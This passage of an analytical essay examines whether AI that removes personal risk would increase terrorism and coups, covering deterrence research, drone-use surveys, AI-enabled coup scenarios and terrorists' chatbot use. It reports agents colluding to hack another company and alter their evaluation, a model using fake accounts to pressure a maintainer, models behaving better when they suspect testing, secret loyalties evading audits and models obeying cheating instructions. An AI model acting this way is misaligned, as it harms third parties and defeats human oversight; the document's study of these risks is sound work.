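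### Where the two sides part

Much of this disagreement is about facts rather than law. LoPucki's argument matters most if people refrain from attacks mainly because of the danger to themselves. Removing that danger would change much less if they mainly lack supporters, skill or a reason to kill. The effect also depends on how much of an attack AI can carry out alone, because anyone still needed for a task could be frightened, refuse or go to the police.

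## Whether people use more violence when they run no risk

Researchers cannot directly test whether people refrain from attempting attacks because they fear for their own safety, since that would require removing the danger for one group of bombers and comparing them with another. The evidence is therefore indirect, and much of it concerns people who are not terrorists.

### Suicide attackers and the people who send them

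Suicide attackers are a counterexample, because neither death nor prison can deter someone who plans to die in the attack. The political scientist Robert Pape argued that many terrorists are so committed that they are "not deterred by fear of punishment or of anything else". If all terrorists were this committed, removing the risk would not change how much violence they used. *Deterring Terrorism* (Trager and Zagorcheva, 2005) uses Pape's data to count 41 suicide attacks in the 1980s, 100 in the 1990s and 174 in the four years from 2000 to 2003.

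The great majority of terrorist attacks in the 1980s and 1990s gave the attacker some chance of survival. The same article cites a count of 2,400 terrorist incidents against American targets alone between 1983 and 1998, while there were 141 suicide attacks on all targets in those two decades. These figures fit the idea that few people are willing to die, though fear may not be the only reason suicide attacks are rare, since each one also loses the group a member.

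Trager and Zagorcheva's main reply is that a large attack needs more than a bomber. It also needs leaders, financiers, people to arrange travel and supplies, and a population that will shelter them. Most of these people intend to live. Financiers are sometimes less fanatical than the bombers, and a government can punish them after an attack if it makes finding them a priority. States that sponsor terrorism are even easier to find. Trager and Zagorcheva think a powerful country can probably deter these states from supporting the largest attacks, because its retaliation is likely to match the scale of the attack.

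They also point out that an attack takes a long time to prepare. Mohammed Atta began planning and recruiting in Hamburg for the September 11, 2001 attacks as early as 1996, and the group spent the next five years arranging money, visas and flying lessons. Early on, success is so uncertain that a fairly mild threat can deter people. Suppose a supporter values a successful attack at 100 and has a 50% chance of being caught. On the day of the attack, when the chance of success is 90%, the expected gain is 90, so only a punishment worse than 180 would deter them. At the start, when the chance of success is 10%, any punishment worse than 20 would be enough. Even someone willing to die in an attack that was sure to succeed might not want to spend five years on one that would probably fail.

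This reply answers the objection about suicide attackers, but it also supports LoPucki's argument. The people governments can frighten are mostly those who raise money, organise and make decisions, and a program might take over some of that work. If a program replaced them, the group would be left with the bombers, who do the physical work and whom governments cannot frighten. But the program's initiator has to act early in the process, when even a modest threat can work.

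### Threatening a cause instead of a life

Governments can also threaten what a group is fighting for. Trager and Zagorcheva's main example is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), which sought greater autonomy for Muslims in the southern Philippines. In 2000, the Philippine army launched an all-out offensive and captured the group's main base, but the MILF fought on, so its members were evidently willing to risk their lives. The group had let foreign militants train in its camps and had worked with al-Qaeda and Jemaah Islamiah, a network in Southeast Asia.

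After September 2001, the United States and the Philippines threatened to put the MILF on the American list of terrorist organisations. The American ambassador also warned that the MILF's region would lose $30 million in aid unless the group cut its links with Jemaah Islamiah. The Philippine government was negotiating with the MILF over autonomy, so the group also risked losing its chance of autonomy. In November 2002, it promised to help the authorities arrest about 100 suspected members of the two networks. It later gave the army intelligence about Abu Sayyaf, a smaller group that funded itself largely through kidnapping.

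Military force was less effective against Abu Sayyaf itself. In 2002, about 1,300 American and more than 3,000 Philippine troops spent six months pursuing the group and killed several hundred of its members. Most of its leaders survived, and the group moved to another island and carried out more bombings.

Trager and Zagorcheva chose the MILF because it had already cooperated with al-Qaeda, which makes it less likely that the group simply did not want to. But this is a single case, and peace talks had begun years before the threats. Their other example is a 1996 agreement in which Hezbollah promised to stop attacking targets inside Israel in return for Israeli restraint towards Lebanese civilians. It was largely holding when they wrote, but Hezbollah and Israel went to war in July 2006. There is also fairly little research on deterring terrorism. According to a review by NSI (2024), such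 research began just over two decades ago, whereas scholars have studied deterrence between states since the 1940s.

If the MILF case is sound, it weakens the assumption that an organisation without human controllers has nothing to lose. The MILF's members feared for their cause as well as their lives, and a program told to win autonomy for a region could also lose its chance of achieving that goal. But unlike a program that nobody controls, the MILF had leaders who could keep a bargain.

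Trager and Zagorcheva accepted that no threat can deter a group that will run any risk and wants exactly the opposite of what the government wants. They thought few groups were like this, and that from the American point of view only parts of al-Qaeda seemed to qualify. Someone who wants every human dead would belong in the same category.

### Whether drones make voters more willing to use force

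Critics of armed drones have long made an argument similar to LoPucki's. They say democracies avoid some wars because voters dislike losing soldiers, so a weapon that puts no soldiers at risk might make wars more common. Walsh and Schulzke (2015), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, tested this on more than 3,000 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online labour market. Each person read one of 12 versions of an invented news story about a planned American attack in Yemen. The attack used drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops, and had one of four purposes, such as fighting terrorists or stopping mass killings. In the drone versions, no American military personnel would be at risk.

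People supported drone strikes more than ground attacks whatever the purpose, but the difference was small, about the same as that between men's and women's support. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that drones might produce majority support for a war when the public was evenly divided but would not make an unpopular war popular.

They ran a similar experiment for their book *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), with a nationally representative sample of 1,000 American adults and 1,202 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. In the representative sample, the odds that a participant gave an attack the fullest possible support were 28% lower when it used ground troops than when it used drones. For example, if 40% had fully supported a drone strike, about 32% would have fully supported sending troops. Support for drones and for piloted aircraft did not differ significantly. Participants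 expected more military deaths from a ground attack, but they did not think it less likely to succeed or more likely to kill civilians, so concern for the soldiers probably explains the lower support.

The effect was even smaller in Europe. Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein (2025), in *Comparative public attitudes about drone strikes*, surveyed 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany. On a seven-point scale, average support was 4.00 for a drone strike and 3.77 for an attack by paratroopers. That gap is about a tenth of a standard deviation, which Alparone and colleagues call potentially negligible. Telling respondents that no military personnel would be at risk raised support for the drone strike only to 4.06, while reminding them that drone strikes have often killed civilians lowered it by more than a point.

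The lack of risk may have no effect. Leaders might choose drones for the conflicts in which ground troops would be in most danger, so people who read about drones may imagine a different war from people who read about troops. *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (2020) describes three experiments that addressed this problem by leading participants to believe that the weather had determined the choice of weapon. Support for drones and for ground troops did not differ in these experiments. This design isolates the effect of risk better than the earlier ones, so its result should count for more.

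None of these surveys included a question about the respondents' own safety. Respondents would be at home whether the government sent drones or paratroopers, so their answers measure concern for other people's lives, not fear for their own. They were also judging an attack by their own government, often on al-Qaeda, and many of them thought the attack was justified. The nearest equivalent in a militant group is a sympathiser deciding whether to approve of an attack. The results suggest that sympathisers would approve only slightly more if their own side ran no risk.

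Removing the risk to soldiers might affect leaders more than voters. Walsh and Schulzke cite research suggesting that American politicians and generals overestimate how much the public minds casualties. A leader who believes that dead soldiers would end their career may use drones freely even if voters would have accepted the deaths. Such a leader is closer than a voter to the position of a human controller, who has something personal to lose. The surveys did not measure this effect on leaders.

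### Cheating through a machine

The best experimental evidence about handing misconduct to AI comes from a die-roll experiment. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked people to report ten private die rolls and paid them one cent for each point they reported. Reporting a six every time would earn 60 cents, while reporting honestly would earn 35 cents on average. Some people reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a machine to report for them, in one of three ways.

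| How people reported the rolls | What they had to do | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| By themselves | Report each result | About 95% |
| Through a machine with explicit rules | State which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Through a machine trained on examples | Choose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of examples | About 50% |
| Through a machine with a general goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

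The first study had 597 participants. A second, with 801, let people choose whether to use the machine. About half did, and their honesty rates were very similar to those in the first study. Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that people dislike seeing themselves as cheats, and that someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to state the lie explicitly.

In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and an AI model. They judged that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some dishonesty, and there was no evidence that they asked for more of it from the model than from the human. The cheating seems to depend more on vague instructions than on whether a human or a machine receives them.

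When someone told the agents to cheat as much as possible, about half of the humans refused, even though they were paid to comply, while the AI models overwhelmingly obeyed. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all several generations old by late 2026. Warnings against cheating made the models less obedient but usually did not eliminate their obedience. The most effective warning was a strongly worded ban on cheating in that particular task.

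These results support two parts of LoPucki's case. An initiator who gave a program only a general financial goal would be much like someone turning the dial, and might accept crimes they would never have ordered. The refusals also show that a human subordinate can be a real restraint, as LoPucki said in reply to Bayern. But the effect of vague instructions has little bearing on someone who wants a restaurant bombed, because that person has to choose violence openly at some point.

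The dice experiments also provide almost no evidence about fear, because participants faced no punishment for cheating in any of the conditions. Even so, 95% of those who reported their own rolls were honest. Conscience, or concern about how they would look, was enough to restrain them. If the same were true of violence, removing the threat of prison would change less than LoPucki expects, and removing people with consciences would change more.

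Killing differs from cheating at dice in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller. Cheating at dice is a small wrong for a small reward, and most people who would do it for 25 cents would not help to kill anyone. But committed militants may see killing as a duty and feel no guilt that a machine could reduce. AI developers also train their models to refuse many requests for help with crime, so the fact that a model will lie about dice is weak evidence that it would help with a bombing.

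Other research on delegation is mixed. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegating to artificial agents made people more cooperative in a game where a group has to contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. It also cites a finding that people cheat about three times as much when they deal with a machine as when they deal with a person, and describes an earlier experiment in which people who had to share money through a human agent tended to pick the agents who gave least.

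*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) cites the dice experiments and presents a mathematical model in which people choose AI agents to act for them. In the model, well-behaved AI increases cooperation at first, but it can eventually make cooperative people rarer and so reduce demand for such AI. The model assumes that delegating does not change how much wrongdoing troubles a person, so it does not test Köbis and colleagues' explanation.

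*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that when a team's mistake had a bad moral outcome, people held a human member more responsible if the other member was an AI than if it was another human. Someone who launched a program expecting friends and colleagues to blame the machine might therefore be wrong. However, the scenarios involved mistakes by people who were still part of the team, and people might judge someone who had given up control of the program differently.

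### What armed groups have done with drones

Armed groups already use drones, which let them attack from a safe distance. ACLED, an organisation that records political violence around the world, counted 469 non-state armed groups that had used drones in an attack at least once in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025 (ACLED, 2025). The total includes gangs and drug cartels as well as insurgents.

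Colombia has had one of the steepest increases in drone attacks. The Guardian reports that ACLED recorded 38 there in 2024 and 149 in 2025, while the defence ministry counted none in 2023, 61 in 2024 and 333 in 2025. The attacks also spread from 12 municipalities to 41 in a year. In Africa, insurgents carried out nearly 60 drone attacks in 2025, almost three times as many as the year before, according to ADF Magazine.

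Among jihadist groups in West Africa, the main user of drones is Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin (JNIM), an al-Qaeda affiliate. Channel Africa's *Jihadist groups expand drone warfare across West Africa* gives ACLED's count of at least 69 JNIM drone strikes in Burkina Faso and Mali since 2023, and about 20 by two Islamic State affiliates. The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026) reports more than 100 cases of JNIM drone violence across the Sahel in three years. The two counts probably cover different areas and types of incident.

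These numbers show that drones have spread, but not that they have caused more violence. A group might use a drone for an attack it would otherwise have made on foot, or for one it would not otherwise have made. To find out whether drones add to the number of attacks, researchers would have to compare the change in each group's total attacks after it got drones with the change over the same period in similar groups that had none.

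In the Sahel, at least, drones do not seem to have replaced riskier attacks. JNIM and its rivals have continued to launch large assaults on military bases. On 29 January 2026, Islamic State's Sahel branch attacked the airport and air base in Niamey, the capital of Niger. Its fighters broke into the hangars where the army kept drones and damaged several aircraft, according to the group's videos, described by Al Jazeera (2026). The branch sent these fighters even though it may also have had drones. Some reports said that it delivered explosives by drone, which would have been its first use of one in Niger (Serwat, 2026, *Reported drone use in the Niamey airport attack*).

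Deaths from terrorism fell worldwide in 2025, even though dozens of groups used drones for the first time. The fall counts against the idea that weapons that are safer for the attacker quickly lead to much more killing, but it does not show that drones are harmless, because many other things affect the total.

Where drones have added to the violence, the attackers' safety may not be the main reason. Drones are cheap and can reach places that gunmen cannot, and ACLED notes that groups can adapt ordinary commercial models. Most of the drone attacks in Colombia targeted police, army patrols and rival armed groups, all of whom can shoot back. A drone protects attackers more from return fire than from a later investigation, and someone who plants a bomb in a restaurant has much more to fear from the police afterwards than from the victims.

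## How AI could change the calculation behind a coup

Unlike a bomb in a restaurant, which kills people whether or not anyone else supports the bomber, a coup succeeds only if soldiers and officials obey the people who say they are now in charge. LoPucki treats the two together as things that people are afraid to attempt, but even a fearless coup plotter needs others to cooperate.

The political scientists Powell and Thyne, who keep a worldwide list of coups, define a coup as an illegal and open attempt by the military or other elites within the state to remove the sitting executive. They count it as a success if the plotters or their agents hold power for at least seven days. A terrorist group that stormed a presidential palace would fall outside this definition because it would not come from within the state, and it would also struggle to hold power for seven days.

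### Why soldiers join a coup or refuse

For the book *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied coup attempts around the world from 1950 to 2000 and interviewed Ghanaian officers who had fought on both sides of several. Singh concludes that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person has "an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*).

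Most of the Ghanaian officers joined the side they expected to win, and told Singh that their political beliefs had little to do with their choice, according to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), a review of Singh's book by a historian of failed coups. Older accounts treated a coup as a battle, which the stronger side wins, or as a kind of election, which the more popular side wins.

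Suppose ten commanders control the troops in a capital, and each will join a coup only if they expect at least six of the others to join. If all ten expect the coup to succeed, they all join and it succeeds, but if all ten expect it to fail, nobody joins and it fails. Only the commanders' expectations differ between the two cases, since their weapons and their opinions of the government are the same.

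In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev in a coup. They had much more force than the resistance led by Boris Yeltsin, but Yeltsin's side convinced the army and the public, largely through misinformation, that officers and soldiers were deserting the plotters in great numbers. According to Orbach, the plotters became almost certain that their troops would not obey them, so they cancelled their attack on the parliament, and the coup soon collapsed. AI could matter because troops that were certain to obey might have changed the outcome.

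Orbach thinks Singh leaves out too much. Seven of the eight case studies in Singh's book come from Ghana, and beliefs mattered more elsewhere. In July 1944, German officers on both sides assumed that soldiers would not follow a coup while Hitler was alive. In February 1936, rebels held much of central Tokyo until the emperor, whom they regarded as divine, ordered the army to put them down. Civilians mattered in Turkey in 2016, when the rebels seized a major television station but the president reached the public through an aide's phone and angry crowds surrounded the tanks. These are good objections to Singh's claim that ideology and civilians hardly matter, but cooperation remains just as important, since in each case the plotters lost because other people would not go along with them.

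### How often coups fail

The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts between 1945 and early 2026, so about 46% of launched coups failed. If the 281 conspiracies it also lists count as failures, the share rises to 59%. *Coups and regimes* uses a different dataset and finds that 245 of 491 attempts since 1950 succeeded, or about half. Success rates vary widely between countries. Nine of Haiti's 13 coup attempts succeeded, and none of Venezuela's 13 did.

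Plotters who fail risk severe punishment. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law, and armed soldiers and police blockaded the National Assembly. Lawmakers broke through and voted to repeal it within hours. In July 2026, the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year prison sentence for Yoon while he was appealing against a life sentence for rebellion (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). Yoon already held the highest office, so this was not a coup in Powell and Thyne's sense, but he took much the same risk.

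The economist Francesco Capozza argues in *When Coups Win* (2026) that plotters move as soon as their prospects justify "the risk of hanging". The success rate of coups therefore reflects how much plotters stand to gain and lose, and we can learn little from it about the governments they attack.

The earlier calculation for an attack can also show how AI might affect coups. If planning takes no effort or money and plotters are caught whenever they fail, an attempt is worthwhile only when the chance of success exceeds L/(V + L), where V is the value of winning and L is the loss from capture. If V and L are equal, plotters wait until they have a 50% chance. Halving L would lower that threshold to about 33%. There would be more coup attempts, but a larger share of them would fail.

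### Three ways AI could replace supporters

An AI-enabled coup is an illegal seizure of state power in which AI does work that used to require human supporters. The main study of the idea is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and cyber offence, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. They describe three dangers.

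Heads of state and military officials could use AI systems that are openly loyal to them. Even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom might refuse an order. AI systems that obeyed one person would remove this check. Nobody would need to announce such a plan. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army under pressure from a rival power buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for which comes first. The robots then carry out some illegal orders.

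The leaders of AI companies are best placed to use hidden loyalties, although government officials or foreign powers might also try. A chief executive whose staff were mostly AI systems could tell them to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to the chief executive. Those systems would build the generation after that, and an army might eventually buy systems with the same loyalty. Forethought expects such loyalties to be hard to find. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted one in small models and found that black-box testing mostly missed it, while a check of the training data caught it.

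The last danger is that a few company executives or senior officials could have sole access to the most capable AI. Even if no army or government had automated anything, they could use it to plan politically, spread propaganda, break into military systems or develop weapons without workers who might expose them. They might also use it to make a coup look certain to succeed, which on Singh's account would go far towards making it succeed. If most officers relied on one AI system for advice, whoever controlled it could have it advise them all to back the same side.

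### Plotters who already hold power

The coup plotters Forethought describes keep control of the AI because they intend to rule with it, and most of them already hold powerful positions. A president can press the army to buy an AI system, and the head of an AI company can decide how its engineers train one. The algorithmic entity LoPucki describes has no human controllers and holds no office. Like a terrorist group, it has no soldiers to replace with machines, and nobody would see its orders as lawful.

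Having no rank would be a serious handicap for an AI program attempting a coup. Singh found that a coup's chance of success rises with the rank of its leaders, partly because generals have the connections to persuade others that the outcome is settled. By that standard, a program would be worse placed than a lieutenant. In Capozza's model, arms, command and closeness to the centre of power matter, but numbers alone add nothing. A program that could run a million copies of itself would gain little unless some of the copies controlled weapons or gave orders that soldiers followed.

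*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) comes closest to imagining a coup by an autonomous AI agent. It compares the Chilean coup of 1973 with one that such an agent organises remotely, and calls the second conceivable in the future. Salvador Allende's coalition had increased its share of the vote to 44% six months before the coup, but he could do little to stop the army from defecting. The comparison shows that popularity does not protect a president against the army. It does not explain how an AI agent would get an army to defect, something the army's own commanders did in Chile.

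The difference between the two kinds of plot could disappear after a coup. Forethought warns that plotters might rely on AI that only appears to share their aims. Their coup could succeed until the AI took power from them. No human would then control the state, even though none of the plotters had wanted that. The AI would have started with the authority of a president or general behind it.

A 2026 follow-up, *Mythos and AI enabled coups*, sees more danger from outsiders. It discusses Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit software weaknesses on its own. The post argues that Mythos reduces the "minimum viable coalition" for targeted disruption, which is the smallest group that could carry it out, whether inside or outside an AI company. Anthropic gave selected organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, early access so that they could repair their systems.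 The post considers this sensible but objects that it let a private company decide who could defend themselves.

The point about smaller groups seems right for sabotage but applies only partly to coups, because a group that shut down a capital's communications would still have nobody obeying it. The disruption would help most if a general was ready to take advantage of it.

### Would the state's own AI stop a coup?

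One objection is that governments could also use AI to detect and resist a plot. Forethought largely accepts this where many people have access to similar systems, since they could keep one another in check. But access may become very unequal. Companies already use their models internally for months before releasing them, and that lead could matter more once AI does the research. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that the first four months after full automation of AI research would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates.

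The objection is strong when the plotters are terrorists or algorithmic entities, which would probably have weaker systems than the state. It does not hold when the head of state is plotting the coup, because the government's own AI might carry it out.

Another objection is that somebody has to occupy the ministries and guard the parliament, which software cannot do. Forethought's military scenarios mostly depend on armies having already deployed large numbers of fully autonomous machines. In 2025, armies designed their AI systems to follow instructions and left human operators responsible for obeying the law. Forethought replies that competition between states could force armies to automate quickly, and that a plotter would not need the whole army. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

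Ten soldiers can take over a country only if thousands of others stand aside, and the same would be true of ten robots. Human soldiers might well be less willing to stand aside for machines. To succeed without their cooperation, a plotter would have to control or disable most of the forces that might intervene. Only one of Forethought's military scenarios doesn't require the army to have automated anything first. In that scenario, a small group rapidly and secretly builds its own robot force.

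Developers may also be able to build in safeguards. *AI-enabled coups*, a study by Forethought, recommends training AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, dividing control of military AI among several officials, and buying it from more than one supplier. Auditors would check models and their training data for hidden loyalties. In an online discussion of the study, a reader suggested that companies never produce a model without safeguards, even for internal use, and someone replied that this was plausible.

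AI that reliably refused illegal orders could make a country safer from coups than it is now. The officers Singh studied joined whichever side they thought would win. Machines that followed only the law would not switch sides because others had, so a plotter could not gain their support by appearing to be winning.

Deciding what the law requires is difficult when two people both claim to be president. Forethought points out that if every AI system deferred to a committee on this, the committee could stage a coup. Identical AI systems might also all fall for the same legal argument, whereas human officers decide separately.

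A leader could also remove the safeguards. Forethought replies that some safeguards, such as the terms of a supplier's contract, are hard for one person to change, and that many potential plotters are opportunists who would act only if a chance arose. This seems reasonable for a company executive or a general, but it is less convincing for a popular president who has already replaced the officials likely to object.

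### Lower risk or fewer supporters

AI does little to reduce what plotters lose if their coup fails, because anyone who intends to rule has to appear in public and give orders, so the police will know whom to arrest.

AI could make a coup less likely to fail by reducing the number of people the plot needs. If each conspirator is 10% likely to inform, as in the earlier invented example, a plot of 20 people has a 12% chance of staying secret, while a plot of three has a 73% chance. A plotter who still needed 20 officers would not get this benefit.

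AI could have a much larger effect on the need for supporters, but this depends mostly on what armies and governments choose to automate. As long as an army's soldiers are human, AI can help a plotter persuade and coordinate them but cannot replace them, unless the plotter has secretly built a separate force. If machines that obeyed one person replaced most of the soldiers, that person would no longer face the main obstacle to a coup. On Capozza's reasoning, the success rate might hardly change even then, because plotters would still wait for the same odds, though they would reach those odds far more often.

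During the transition, a plotter would still need some human allies, and those allies would have good reason to hesitate. Forethought notes that a new ruler could replace even loyal supporters with AI. Capozza finds that people will not join a junta if they fear it enough. An officer who expected to be no longer needed a year after the coup might therefore prefer to defend the government.

None of this helps a terrorist group or an algorithmic entity much, because neither would begin with an army, automated or not. LoPucki's argument is therefore weaker for coups than for bombings. A program that did not fear death would have one less reason to hold back than a human plotter, but it would still have to find soldiers willing to obey it.

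## What AI agents can do alone and how terrorists use AI now

An AI agent that couldn't recruit soldiers for a coup might still manage a bombing campaign, which needs far fewer people. To sustain the campaign without human controllers, it would need an income, computing power, an identity that banks and suppliers accept, people to do physical work, and some way to survive attempts to stop it. How much it would gain by acting without human controllers depends partly on how many of these things AI agents can now get for themselves. Terrorists already use AI, but that is a different kind of evidence, because a chatbot that can answer questions about bombs may be unable to run a terrorist organisation.

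### What a program would have to manage by itself

For *Signals in the Noise* (2026), Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists about how outsiders might detect AI systems operating outside human control. One of the two kinds of system they describe escapes from wherever it was running and gathers resources on its own. In June 2026, they wrote that AI systems had not fully demonstrated the abilities this requires, but that the gap was closing rapidly.

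The other kind needs no new abilities. An institution deploys an agent for ordinary work, and the agent goes further than anyone intended. In December 2025, Amazon's cloud business gave a coding agent a routine bug to fix. The agent deleted the live system to rebuild it, causing a 13-hour outage.

An algorithmic entity with a terrorist goal would fall between the two. Its initiator would supply the first company, computer and bank balance, so the program would not have to escape from anywhere. But it would have to replace these by itself if the police seized them or the money ran out.

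Earning money has been harder for AI than LoPucki's vending-machine example suggests. In 2025, Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money, partly because customers talked the model into giving discounts. Agents have improved a great deal since then, and a rich initiator could leave the program a fortune. A shortage of income would limit a long campaign more than a single attack.

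An agent would also depend on a supplier for computing power. Bollinger and colleagues point out that the most capable agents do their reasoning on computers owned by a small number of cloud providers, which they call the most reliable place to look for an agent that has escaped human control. A provider that can see an agent can presumably also cut it off. The agent could avoid this by running a model on its own machines, where outsiders would see much less of it, but the police could search the building that housed them.

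*RepliBench* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the skills an AI system would need to copy itself. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten tries in 15 of 20 groups of tasks. Models could rent cloud computers, for example, but they struggled to pass the checks that companies use to confirm who a customer is, and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. Those models are now old, and newer ones are probably better at setting up lasting copies because agents have improved at long tasks. Identity checks may remain an obstacle for longer, because they require a person, however capable the program is. This is one reason an existing company with a bank account would be so useful to an AI agent.

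AI agents can hire people for physical errands through RentAHuman, a website that opened in early 2026. But paying a stranger to plant a bomb is very different from paying one to collect a parcel, and, as noted earlier, each person hired for a violent task might go to the police.

A campaign carried out entirely by computer would avoid that risk, but terrorists have achieved little this way so far. In *When AI Agents Recruit*, Yeo (2026) describes the United Cyber Caliphate, an Islamic State hacking group active in 2016 and 2017, which mostly defaced websites and stole data. A 2017 assessment found no terrorist cyberattack that had caused physical damage, and Yeo thinks this largely remains true. One reason was that the groups lacked the necessary expertise, much of which AI agents now have.

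### Two incidents in July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face began with an OpenAI evaluation of how well its agents could hack. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), said that five agents also used other agents' work to run commands on the company's own research computers and change the evaluation's settings.

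The number of agents is the most important detail for the argument about deterrence. In the earlier invented example, where each member of a human conspiracy is 10% likely to inform, a plot of 50 people has about a 0.5% chance of staying secret. Here, 700 agents worked together long enough to break into another company. LoPucki had expected copies of a program to cooperate easily because they share the same code, and this is the best evidence so far that he was right. But agents running on a company's computers leave records that human conspirators usually don't, and METR could study their reasoning afterwards.

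The agents were much less independent than an algorithmic entity would be. OpenAI had given them a hacking task and the computers to do it on, so they did not have to earn money, pass an identity check or hire anyone. They attacked Hugging Face without being told to, but nothing suggests that they were trying to hurt people.

That same month, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute, which had given the model internet access and switched off the safeguards against hacking, says no harm resulted. It later replayed the scenario. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. Yet when the researchers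 asked it separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful.

This is close to the program LoPucki feared, which can predict the harm it will do but doesn't let that affect its decision. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their output more often stated that they were being tested, so their better behaviour might not carry over to real situations.

In July, Yeo argued that the next danger was an AI agent that finds vulnerable people online, wins their trust and draws them into extremism. That would depend on agents being able to create and run false identities on their own. Mythos 5 had done part of this with its fake accounts, though to pressure a programmer rather than to recruit anyone.

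Together, the incidents strongly suggest that agents sometimes do things nobody asked them to do. They provide little evidence that an agent could support itself for months while its owners and the police tried to shut it down.

### How Boko Haram uses chatbots

The fullest account of AI use inside a terrorist group comes from Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher who has studied the Nigeria-based jihadist movement Boko Haram for almost a decade. She conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of its two main factions in the summer of 2025 and early 2026 (Juelich 2026, *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*).

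The former members described using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. They asked for help with weapons and tactics before attacks, advice during them and a review afterwards. Foreign jihadists came to the camps between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders, and 30 to 50 people attended one session. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) reports that the group used AI throughout 2024 and as recently as mid-2025.

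If the interviews are accurate, by October 2024 Boko Haram was already using chatbots to work out why attacks had gone wrong, which was earlier than many researchers had realised. That month, Cook and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed whether terrorists were using AI to process and analyse data, and judged that general-purpose AI still struggled with tasks involving many steps.

Both factions set up units of between five and 20 people to put questions to the chatbots and pass the answers to commanders, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools and had to send their questions up the chain of command. AI therefore created new jobs without replacing anyone who gave orders, and several people handled each answer before any attack based on it.

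It may, however, have changed how many fighters the group put in danger. One man recalled an operation in which 60 out of 200 fighters died, and said the group had learned with AI's help that it sometimes made sense to send only 20. Any good adviser might help a human organisation become more efficient in this way.

The interviews cannot establish how much difference AI made. People who have left a group may misremember or exaggerate what it did. They also had reason to be impressed by AI, which some of them had only just encountered. HSToday notes that the study does not measure the improvement or claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. Still, 27 people from rival factions described much the same practices, so they are unlikely to have made them up.

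### Plots by individuals and small groups

Outside Africa, the evidence comes mostly from police cases. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) counts at least eleven plots by terrorists and other extremists that involved generative AI, all in Europe or North America since January 2025. ICCT's *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026) analyses twelve violent plots in which the plotters had help from chatbots. It opens with a teenager arrested in Montreal in late August, whom the police suspect of planning a school attack, possibly with AI.

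McElroy (2026) reports in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell used ChatGPT for research before a deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, discusses cases from 2025 and 2026, including the bombing of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas and a school stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland. DW describes a shift in 2025 towards using AI to plan attacks, after three to four years in which extremist groups had mainly used it to produce propaganda.

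These numbers are small. Europol's *EU TE-SAT 2026* (2026) counts 45 terrorist attacks and 486 arrests for terrorism-related offences in the European Union in 2025 alone. ICCT's count covers two continents and nearly two years, and it includes plots that never became attacks, so known AI use probably occurs in only a minority of cases. The real share could be much larger, because police do not always search suspects' chatbot conversations or publish what they find. It will also rise simply because more people are using AI for everything.

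A few cases raise the possibility that chatbots contribute to someone's decision to attack, not only to the planning. Jaswant Singh Chail, who planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II, had become romantically attached to a chatbot that encouraged him. In 2024, Singapore detained two teenagers who had pledged allegiance to Islamic State after long conversations with chatbots. Yeo thinks the chatbots reinforced beliefs that these people already held, and finds no evidence that any organisation has used chatbots to radicalise people. GNET argues that ordinary chatbots can shape a person's grievances and intentions even when no extremist is directing the process.

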